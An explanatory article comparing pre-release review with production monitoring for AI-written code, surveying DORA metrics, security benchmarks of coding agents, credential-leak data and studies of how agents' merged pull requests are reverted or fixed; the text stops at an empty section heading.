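# Checking AI-written software: review before release or monitoring in production?

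## What does checking software before and after release involve?

Software teams look for defects both before a new version reaches its users and while people are using it. In pre-release checks, developers read one another's code, run automated tests and scan for familiar kinds of mistake. A few also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Production monitoring happens after release and involves watching the live system, which engineers call production, for problems, sending alerts and repairing what breaks. Nearly every team does some of both. AI tools write code faster than people can read it, and engineers disagree about how much of the checking should now happen after release.

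### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes. A developer could write the change by hand or with a coding assistant, an AI tool that suggests code while a person writes. Increasingly, developers give such jobs to a coding agent, an AI system that edits the codebase, runs tests and proposes changes with little human input. This switch is recent even at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models internally, describes staff in 2023–2025 copying short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. Agents there now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

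Before passing code on, its author, whether human or machine, usually fixes errors that stop it from compiling or make it crash the first time it runs. If the author has misunderstood the task, that mistake remains in the code because the author is working from the misunderstanding.

The author then opens a pull request, which submits the code changes for a colleague to review before they join the main codebase. Human review is the check most likely to find code that runs correctly but does the wrong thing. For example, the shop may never allow two discount codes on sale items, but nobody mentioned this in the request. Reviewers also object to needless complexity and to code that will be hard for others to change. They are much worse at predicting how a program will behave under heavy traffic, and their limited time becomes a bigger problem as the volume of code grows.

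Automated tests usually run on the same pull request. Each test gives part of the program a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Unit tests check a single function, integration tests check several parts together, and tests accumulated over the years show whether the change has broken something that used to work. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody wrote a test for two discount codes that together exceed an item's price, the shop may end up owing its customers money. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also misread the request the same way in both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

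Code scanning examines a program's code without running it. Scanners search for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as a customer's typed text going straight into a database query, a password left in a file, or an outdated library with a published flaw. Many of these are vulnerabilities, meaning defects that an attacker can exploit. Scanning does less well with mistakes specific to one business, such as code that lets one customer spend another customer's voucher, because they may not match any known pattern.

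Once a reviewer approves the change, the team merges it and deploys it to the live servers. Deployment exposes faults that depend on the live environment, such as a missing setting or a database that still has last month's layout. Teams can limit the damage in several ways. In a canary release, they send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of deployed code on or off for chosen users. A rollback returns the live system to its previous version.

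In live operation, the change meets real customers, data and load, along with every other change released that week. Some defects can appear only under these conditions. How fast a team understands them depends on observability, the ability to work out what a live system is doing, and why, from the data it emits. A crash is easy to notice because error counts jump and trigger an alert. A discount that is four pounds too large triggers no alert, and the shop may not find out until its accountant notices. Both are escaped defects, meaning defects that pre-release checks missed and that reached production. However, only the crash is likely to be counted in statistics on incidents, which are unplanned disruptions or degradations of a service that need a response.

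### Measuring what goes wrong after release

The most familiar measurements come from DORA, originally DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme now at Google that surveys software teams. Harvey's *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* sets out five. Three describe throughput, or how readily changes move through the system. Change lead time is the time from committing code to having it live, deployment frequency is how often a team deploys, and failed deployment recovery time is how long the team takes to recover when a deployment goes wrong.

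The remaining two metrics together measure what DORA calls delivery instability. Change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure in production needing repair, typically by a rollback or a hurried patch. Rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only to fix a problem in production. In *DORA 2025*, an analysis for the research firm RedMonk, Stephens (2025) expects unplanned deployments to outnumber outright failures, so rework rate can capture problems that change failure rate misses.

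Both measures capture defects only when somebody notices a problem and acts on it, so they miss undiscovered vulnerabilities. Harvey also warns against combining the figures across teams, because a mobile app and a mainframe fail in different ways and for different reasons. The same warning applies to most of the industry averages that people quote about AI.

Web companies were testing in production, using canary releases and feature flags, long before AI coding tools existed, because no test environment fully reproduces real users and traffic. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that DORA's first study, in 2014, already covered failed changes and the time teams took to recover. DORA narrowed the recovery measure in 2023 to failures caused by a change, which excluded events such as data-centre outages, and added rework rate in 2024. Recording failures doesn't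 go as far as looking for them in production, but teams were already planning for some defects to get through when people wrote nearly all the code.

### How much code AI now writes

The broadest recent figure comes from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Reock, in *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, reports that AI wrote 52.7% of code across more than 500 organisations in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 and 34% in the first quarter of 2026. In DX's *AI in engineering*, a podcast about the same data, Reock specifies that the figure covers merged code, not suggestions that developers discarded. DX does not explain how it counts lines that an AI tool drafted and a person then rewrote. Its customers also already invest in measuring their developers, and the share may be lower at other firms.

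Anthropic's share is much higher. In its stock market prospectus, filed in October 2026, the company stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company did not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not give the amount of code that goes live without human edits. The company's earlier figure, more than 80% in May 2026, is easier to interpret because it counts lines merged to production.

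The definition of AI-written code can affect its measured share more than months of AI progress. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier outside estimate, put the AI share at roughly 50% of merged lines, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that are run once and discarded. Merged code is the better measure for checking, since throwaway scripts seldom reach customers.

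The volume of code matters at least as much as who or what wrote it. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Montoro reports that the prospectus put the average daily volume per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of that jump may come from a different way of counting. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity, which is surely right, but unnecessary lines need checking too.

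### Two claims that often run together

The growth in code has prompted two claims. The first is a factual claim that AI is shifting the discovery of defects into production. Failure rates, incident records and studies of merged code can provide evidence for or against it. The second is a recommendation that teams should do most of their checking in production.

Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A team that sees more defects escaping might respond by writing better tests or merging less. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code, which is the sort of pressure the factual claim describes. Yet the company has added a pre-release check, an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can merge. Conversely, a team might prefer to rely on monitoring in production even if AI had changed nothing, because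 it believes real traffic exposes faults that no test would.

The recommendation depends largely on how much harm a defect does before somebody stops it, and on whether stopping it undoes the harm. The shop can afford a week of over-generous discounts, but even a quick rollback of the release can't undo a leak of its customer list.

Stephens reviews DORA's surveys, which linked AI use with greater instability in both 2024 and 2025, and concludes that the ability to restore a system to a known good state is "more critical than ever". This comes close to recommending less checking before release, but Stephens argues only for better recovery, which a team could pursue without dropping any tests.

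### Counting the defects that escape

A simple identity helps in judging both claims:

**escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − share caught)**

The share caught is the proportion of defects that all the pre-release checks together find. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week with an average of 0.2 defects in each, and its checks catch 80% of them. The team introduces 20 defects a week, and four get past the checks. The table shows what happens as the team speeds up. The numbers are invented, but the rise from 100 to 135 changes is close to the 37% increase in complexity-weighted pull requests per engineer that Reock found over four quarters.

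| Case | Changes a week | Defects per change | Share caught | Escaped defects a week | Escapes per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.20 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| More changes | 135 | 0.20 | 80% | 5.4 | 4 |
| More changes, more defects in each | 135 | 0.25 | 80% | 6.75 | 5 |
| The same, with better checks | 135 | 0.25 | about 88% | 4 | 3 |

When the number of changes rises but the code and the checks are no worse, the team still has 35% more escaped defects to deal with. Production still accounts for one in five of the defects found. So the factual claim has a weak form, that more defects reach production because more changes are made, and a strong form, that the checks catch a smaller proportion of defects. Evidence for the weak form is much easier to find.

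The change failure rate may not show the weak form at all. If each change goes out in its own deployment and each escaped defect causes one failure, the rate is 4% (the industry benchmark Reock uses) in both of the first two rows, but the engineer on call still has to deal with the extra failures.

Even if AI writes code as carefully as people do, defects per change can rise because each change is bigger. According to DX, the average pull request grew from 42 lines to 72. If defects rose in proportion to length, 0.2 per change would become 0.34, and at 135 changes a week, more than nine defects would get through. Defects may well not rise in proportion, but the table's figure of 0.25 is not exaggerated.

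To hold escapes at four despite both increases, the checks must catch about 88% of defects, up from 80%. The share that slips through must therefore fall from 20% to about 12%, a reduction of two fifths. A team whose changes rose eightfold, with 0.2 defects in each, would need to catch 97.5% to keep escapes at four.

The share of defects caught before release depends on several checks in a row. If review finds half of all defects, and tests and scanning find 60% of the rest, together they catch 80%. Another check that caught a third of the remaining defects would raise the total to nearly 87%. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had led to incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, it found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. However, engineers wrote that code, and only some of the bugs that escape cause incidents.

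The three terms also affect one another. Brian Houck, a researcher at DX, argues in the podcast that reviewers are more likely to approve large pull requests without checking them carefully. If so, bigger changes both raise the number of defects and lower the share caught. The identity also treats all defects alike, counting a crooked button and a leaked database as one each. It leaves out production monitoring, which affects how long an escaped defect stays live and how many people it reaches.

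## How often does AI-written code contain security vulnerabilities?

Defects per change is the hardest of the three terms in that identity to measure, because people disagree about what counts as a defect. Vulnerabilities are easier to study than most defects. Public catalogues list the common kinds, scanners can search for many of them, and researchers can check whether a suspected flaw is real by attacking the program. Published rates for AI-written code range from about one file in eight to well over half of all tasks. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted.

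### A test of 80 small tasks

Veracode, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, has run the same test on more than 100 AI models since 2025. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers the latest round. Each of the test's 80 tasks is a single function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python with some lines missing. A comment describes what those lines should do, and the model fills them in.

Each combination of a language and one of four weakness classes has five tasks. The classes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. The company picked classes in which both secure and insecure code can do the job, and the prompt never mentions security. If the finished function compiles, the company checks it for the flaw with its own code scanner.

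Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) prints a sample task. A Python function has opened a database, and the model must fetch the record that matches a user ID somebody has typed in. Here are an insecure and a safe way to finish it:

```python
# Insecure: the typed text becomes part of the command
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '{user_id}'")

# Safe: the typed text travels separately, as a value
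cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

Both versions find the right person when somebody types an ordinary ID, so both pass a test that uses only ordinary IDs. But the insecure version is open to SQL injection. If an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every record and the function returns the whole table. The safe version looks for a user with that strange ID and finds nobody.

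The 11 models in the 2026 round wrote secure code in 56% of tasks on average and introduced a known vulnerability in the other 44%. The first report, in 2025, put the flawed share at 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 68% secure, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%. Almost everything compiled. Results varied far more between weakness classes than between models:

| Weakness class | What an attacker can do | Secure completions |
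|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Read or forge data that an outdated algorithm fails to protect | 87% |
| SQL injection | Send commands to the database | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another visitor's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Put false entries in the system's log | 12% |

Python had the highest secure share at 63%, followed by C# at 58%, JavaScript at 57% and Java at 30%. These breakdowns seem to include the older models too, since the four class figures average about 49%, not 56%.

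Veracode has a plausible explanation for the gap between vulnerability classes. The safe way to build a database query is the same whatever the data, so a model can learn it as a fixed pattern. To prevent cross-site scripting, a programmer has to know whether a piece of text came from a visitor and whether a web page will later display it, and often neither is clear from a single function.

The overall score therefore depends heavily on which classes are included. Leaving out log injection would raise the average of the class figures from 49% to 62%, and leaving out cryptography instead would lower it to 37%, even though the models' ability to write secure code would not change.

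The company concludes that security has stalled while other abilities have improved. Its averages support that, and they show little benefit from larger models or from models specialised in coding. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better, at 56% against 51%. The results for individual models are less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51%, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 62%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) also gives the 62% figure. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, four points above this year's top score, but on an 80-task test that is a difference of about three tasks.

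### From test tasks to production code

The 44% failure rate can't be applied to AI-written code in general, because every task in the test gave the model an opportunity to make one of four mistakes, and most code gives no such opportunity. In the online shop, a function that adds up a basket can't contain an SQL injection, because it never touches the database. Veracode's infographic about the results, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), mistakenly applies the rate to "half a codebase", on the grounds that AI now writes about half of committed code.

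Suppose AI writes 1,000 functions for the shop, and 30 of them involve a choice like the ones in the test. At a 44% failure rate, about 13 of those, or 1.3% of all the functions, would be flawed before any review or scanning. The figure of 30 is invented, and a banking system would surely have more. The calculation also leaves out every other kind of vulnerability. The company deliberately avoided classes of vulnerability where the right answer depends on knowing the application, such as which files a user may open, and these are among the harder ones for AI.

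The test also has no baseline from professional developers given the same 80 functions, with the same comments and no mention of security, so the 44% can't show that AI is worse than they are. Developers who could see only one function might also miss that a variable holds text from an untrusted source.

A scanner that checks a function in isolation may flag it even though another part of the program has already made the text harmless. The company reduced such false alarms by choosing classes of vulnerability on which it considers its scanner very accurate, but the scanner still checked each function without the rest of the program. The company also didn't test whether the code worked, so a model could pass by leaving out the database query, although a manual check of a small sample found that this was extremely rare.

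Veracode has a clear commercial interest in these results. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for its report, recommends the company's own repair tool and package firewall. However, the company publishes its method and says that it tested raw models, not agents or teams with other safeguards. Its measurements deserve more trust than the inference that half of a codebase is vulnerable.

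The results are also similar to an early finding. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) recounts that in 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new coding assistant, and found roughly 40% of its completions vulnerable in security-relevant situations. The tasks were different, so the similar numbers don't show that there was no progress in those five years.

### Whole programs under attack

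Unlike the models in Veracode's test, coding agents see the whole project and can revise their work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that makes their code secure. It made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The agent had to fill in functions, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project from a specification that didn't mention security. Some hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and others attacked it while it ran.

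Five of the six agents produced working code in about 90% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 was the most secure, with code that both worked and withstood the attacks in 25.1% of tasks. For the others, the figure was between 16.4% and 24.7%.

An agent can test its work carefully and still leave it open to attack, as one attempt by Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, shows. The task was to rebuild a Java service that imports uploaded archives. Kimi-K3 compiled the project, wrote its own test, and expanded that test from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug with corrupt archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read uploaded files using a library's default setting, which lets a file specify which Java classes the program creates objects from. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the library's safe setting instead.

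An agent usually took about as many steps to write a secure solution as a vulnerable one, which suggests that most of the testing and revising went into making the code work. Larger tasks didn't make the code less secure. The agents completed fewer of them, but the share of code that both worked and was secure stayed level or rose between the function tasks and the largest ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code follows the original structure and repeats its flaw, while an agent building a module chooses its own checks.

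The type of vulnerability mattered here too. Across all six agents, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were working and secure. These tasks require checks that a careful programmer adds routinely, such as making sure that data fits the space reserved for it. Fewer than 1% of attempts were working and secure when the risk was revealing information to the wrong person. Preventing that requires a decision about who may see what, which the specification didn't include.

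The 25.1% is no better than the 44% as an estimate for ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues kept only cases where the original code worked but failed the security tests, and they favoured complicated fixes in large projects. The original developers' code would therefore score zero. Security experts reviewed 120 of the agents' failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced this published code from memory, including the vulnerability. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and was also one of the models tested. It ranked in the middle.

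Results look much better when the tasks don't start from known failures. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of BaxBench, an academic benchmark in which a model writes the server side of a small web application and testers then try to exploit it. When the model was given no security reminder, 17 of 26 working applications resisted every attack in the first run, 16 of 23 in the second and 18 of 24 in the third. Each run had 28 assignments, so between 57% and 64% of assignments produced a working application that resisted every attack. Resisting a fixed set of attacks doesn't prove that a program is secure, so all these figures may overstate the code's security.

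### Security instructions and surrounding code

To test whether careless prompts explain most of these flaws, Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one added line asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two of the others gained about 16 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The agents' code worked about as often as before, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which lost about three points. Adding such a reminder takes little effort and is well worth doing, but most of the tasks still didn't end with code that was both working and secure. The reminder did almost nothing for flaws that depend on who may see which data.

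More detailed instructions have mixed effects. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a tool gave the model written security requirements. The number of applications that worked and resisted every attack rose from 17 to 23 in one run and from 16 to 20 in another. In the third run, it fell from 18 to 15 because fewer applications worked at all.

Agents may also miss safeguards that already exist in the project. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 145 tasks built from published vulnerabilities, and marks the code elsewhere in each project that would help a programmer avoid the flaw. In 99 of the tasks, a programmer could work out the security requirement from the marked code but not from the prompt and the file under repair alone. Agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of their runs.

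One of the tasks involves an image library that crashed on GIF files with a width of zero. The library's readers for other formats already rejected zero-width images. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 extracts from the project that lacked this check, the GIF reader it wrote passed the functional tests but crashed under attack every time. When the extracts included the check from another reader, the model copied it and the attack failed every time. This supports Veracode's point about missing context, and shows that access to the whole project isn't enough if the agent never opens the right file.

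Coding agents can introduce vulnerabilities by copying insecure code from elsewhere in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once existed. The researchers removed the code at each place and prepared two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. Agents filled in the same gap in both versions, and the researchers then ran an input known to trigger the old flaw.

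GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. Across five models, including the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and every model dropped by at least 25. The task was identical in both versions, so the surrounding code must account for the difference. Warnings not to copy bugs, or general reminders about security, reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. The test is small, and each result covers only one known flaw, so code that passed may have had others.

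When asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This makes a separate review step look promising, and a later section discusses it along with other automated checks.

It also complicates the simple identity for escaped defects, which assumes that the number of defects per change does not depend on what escaped earlier. If agents copy flaws from the surrounding code, each vulnerability that reaches the codebase can lead to more in later changes. Sun and colleagues worry about this cycle, although they tested only one step of it.

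### Comparisons with human code

There is much less evidence on whether AI adds vulnerabilities that people would have avoided. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks typically have no matched human-written code, and that direct comparisons are few and narrow.

One of the larger comparisons, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that serious vulnerabilities were more common in the AI-written code. That code was also simpler and more repetitive, while the human code had more design and maintenance problems. The comparison dates from August 2025, so it can't cover the models developers use now. Experiments in which people program with an AI assistant haven't settled the question either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* describes two such studies as reaching partly conflicting conclusions.

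It is hard to compare the security of AI-written and human-written code fairly because, in practice, developers choose which jobs to give to AI. Its code will look safer if they give it routine work, and less safe if they use it mainly for quick prototypes. Giving people and agents the same tasks and attacking both sets of programs would avoid this bias, but professional developers' time is expensive.

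Scans of real repositories don't rely on tasks designed to elicit vulnerabilities. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files on the code-hosting site GitHub that developers had attributed to AI tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 12.1% of the files contained at least one detectable weakness. A file usually holds several functions, so the rate per function would be lower. But scanners miss some flaws, and developers who openly credit an AI tool may not be typical.

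Rates are higher in security-related work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a scan of 675 such pull requests written by coding agents. The scanner found a new weakness in 15 of the 69 Copilot pull requests that were still open (22%). For Cursor, another coding tool, it found one in 5 of the 12 open pull requests (42%), compared with 11.1% of those that developers had accepted. Reviewers may have held back some of the flawed changes, but 12 pull requests are too few to establish that.

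This evidence supports the claim that an agent given an ordinary request, with no mention of security, will often produce a program that works but that an attacker can exploit. It doesn't support the broader claim that AI writes less secure code than people do. Because working code passes functional tests even when it is exploitable, and vulnerabilities rarely trigger alerts in production, as a later section explains, a person or tool has to look for them specifically.

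### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Vulnerabilities found in released software are more direct evidence that flaws get past checks before release. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks those that AI-written code introduced. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the researchers scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. They rated 43 of these high or critical.

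To attribute a vulnerability, the researchers trace the faulty code back to the commit, or saved set of changes, that introduced it, then look for signs of an AI tool. AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours* lists such signs, including a bot's email address, a characteristic commit message and a line naming the tool as co-author. The AI model GPT-5.4 verified the recent cases on the dashboard, and the lab warns that its results may contain errors.

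The share of vulnerabilities that AI causes can't be calculated by dividing 78 by 46,831, which gives less than 0.2%. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to know which lines to trace. Many developers also leave no sign that they used AI. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said that the count, then 74, was a lower bound, not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 300 security advisories that appears to be largely AI-written. The team could confirm only around 20 cases there because most traces of the tools were gone.

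The monthly count has risen quickly, from six cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code would produce a rise like this even if the code were no worse than before. So would more developers leaving the co-author line in place, or more people searching for vulnerabilities. The figures are therefore good evidence for the weaker claim that more defects are reaching production, but little evidence about the rate of defects in AI-written code.

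One version of OpenClaw let users list the people allowed to send it messages, but compared the list with each sender's display name. Senders could change that name, so an attacker could get past the check by adopting a permitted one. In another project, MyTube, a stranger could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. In both cases, the code failed to enforce a rule about who may do what, and agents in the benchmarks also had difficulty with such rules.

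### Leaked credentials

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers 1.94 billion public commits made on GitHub in 2025. It found exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 1.5% of all commits and in 3.2% of those with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author. GitGuardian sells software for detecting such leaks.

The company counts a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool's bot account made it, or if a human made it and the message includes a "Co-Authored-By" line with the tool's email address. The Claude Code comparison uses the co-author line. Anyone can delete that line, and people who paste code from a chatbot never add one, so the comparison group, which the company calls human, must contain a good deal of unlabelled AI code.

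The doubled rate was also temporary. According to GitGuardian, the leak rate in Claude Code commits peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for other commits. The company notes that the fall coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, but thinks changes in how people worked with the tool may also have helped.

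These monthly figures don't fit the yearly one. A yearly rate of 3.2% means 32 in every 1,000 commits leaked something, which is more than the 31 secrets per 1,000 in the worst month, so the two must have been counted differently. The monthly rise and fall is more informative than the annual average because Claude Code's monthly commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. That growth could also explain much of the increase in the Radar's cases a few months later.

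Commit size accounts for a large part of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, and a longer commit has more lines that could contain a password. At the August peak, Claude Code commits had 2.4 times as many leaks per commit as human ones, but with twice as many lines, that is about 1.2 times as many per line. The higher rate per commit is still the relevant one for a reviewer deciding whether to approve a single pull request.

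Unlike most vulnerabilities, a leaked key is dangerous without any further mistake. Anyone who finds it can use it until the owner cancels it, and owners are slow to do that. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. Rolling back the release doesn't help, because the key remains in the project's public history.

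## How does AI-written code hold up after it is merged?

A researcher can find a leaked key by reading the code. An ordinary functional defect, such as a discount that is too large, is harder to count as an escaped defect, because the researcher needs to know that a team deployed the change, that the live system then misbehaved, and that the change was the cause. Public repositories seldom record deployments or how the live system behaved. Users of an open-source library may get a merged change weeks later, in the next release, or never install it. Studies of merged code therefore rely on indirect signs of defects, mainly reverts (which undo a change), later edits to the same code, and bug fixes.

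Most of these studies draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. For 33,596 of the pull requests, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), the dataset also includes review comments, commits and related issues. Researchers can therefore compare named products in real projects. However, the dataset does not record deployments, and Li and colleagues list which agent pull requests "reach production and persist" as a question for future research.

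### Ninety days after merging

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University combined those 33,596 pull requests with 4,027 written by people. The human pull requests came from the same seven months and from 810 repositories where agents also worked. Kraishan then followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days.

For each pull request, Kraishan looked up the later commits to the file it had changed most. The pull request counted as reverted if one of those commits had a message that looked like a revert. Kraishan measured later edits, or churn, as the number of follow-up commits per 100 lines in the original change.

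| Author | Median lines changed | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% | 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Codex's is lower and Devin's is higher. The combined rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but Codex supplied three quarters of the agents' merged pull requests. The rate for the other four together is about 13%. An average across agents can therefore be better or worse than the human rate, depending on which agent supplied most of the code. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters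 more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

The code itself differed less by author. In a study of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, authorship accounted for about 1% of the variation in nesting and branching, 5% of the variation in maintenance warning signs, such as overlong lines and "TODO" notes, and 10% of the variation in comments. Codex's code had slightly fewer of the warning signs than people's code. The patterns the study called "defect-prone" were all security-related, and they were slightly less common in the agents' pull requests than in people's.

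Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 lines against 5.3 for people. This is mostly because its pull requests were larger, with a median of 495 lines against 52 for people. Three follow-up commits give a churn of 0.6 for a pull request of 495 lines and 5.8 for one of 52 lines. The difference in the total number of follow-up commits was negligible.

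The revert rates have problems too. Kraishan describes no step to confirm that a revert undid the pull request in question rather than another change to the same file, so busy files may inflate the count. The comparison with human pull requests is also imprecise. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 shared repositories, yet the revert rate for Codex covers 17,756. At least 8,000 of those must come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, and some of those projects may revert changes less often.

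### Later edits and confirmed fixes

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 AIDev repositories until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. Agents' lines did not change sooner than people's in the same projects. When each pull request had equal weight, agents' lines were about 17% less likely to change at any given moment. The researchers treat an edit as neutral and warn that it "does not imply a defect". Developers also edit code to add features or tidy it up.

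In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis. Code from the agents that people supervise closely, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in all but one version. Devin's code appeared to last longer, less long or equally long depending on the method, partly because a single pull request contained 41.7% of its lines. The researchers also repeated Kraishan's churn comparison on their own data. Once they accounted for differences between repositories, no agent differed significantly from people. They did not repeat the revert comparison, so it is unknown whether the gap between Codex and Devin would remain after the same adjustment.

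They estimate that only about one in four later changes fixed a defect, whether agents or people wrote the original code. Commit messages don't reliably show which changes were fixes. A keyword search counted one commit as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:", but the commit only restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to satisfy an automated check.

Agents' code plausibly gets more bug fixes than people's, but this is not settled. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, so its data include newer agents than AIDev does. Agents' lines and people's lines changed at similar rates overall, but developers made bug fixes to agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, with a wide margin of error (5% to 112% higher). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Rahman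 and colleagues tried the same design on their data. The rate of bug fixes was 32% lower for agents' code than for people's when changes were labelled mainly by keyword, and 37% higher when AI models labelled them. Neither result was statistically significant.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count of escaped defects. The researchers looked for later pull requests that corrected a specific earlier one, starting with fixes that merged within 30 days and touched at least one of the same files. An AI model, which they had checked against human judgements, then read each pair and decided whether the second pull request repaired the first.

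Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 1,032 were followed by a bug fix to the same file, but only 203 of these (about one in five) had a fix confirmed to correct a fault in the earlier change. This is a strong reason to distrust any study that counts such fixes without reading them.

In the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix, against 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. This is the best evidence that agents' merged code has more functional defects, although the difference is only about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. Nearly all the agents' fixes were to code from Codex or Devin, because the comparison ended in June 2025, when the sample had few pull requests from other agents.

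Over a slightly longer period, 5.5% of Codex's pull requests needed a confirmed fix, the highest rate of the five agents. Yet Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study. A team can repair a faulty change without reverting it, so a low revert rate may reflect how a project handles mistakes more than how many there are.

Even a confirmed fix may not mean that a defect reached users. Half of the fixes that appeared within 30 days came in the first week, possibly before the next release. The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes, some of which may have continued unfinished work. Rahman and colleagues read 20 cases in which Devin edited its own merged code and found that 14 continued the work of the original pull request.

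### Tracing bugs back to their source

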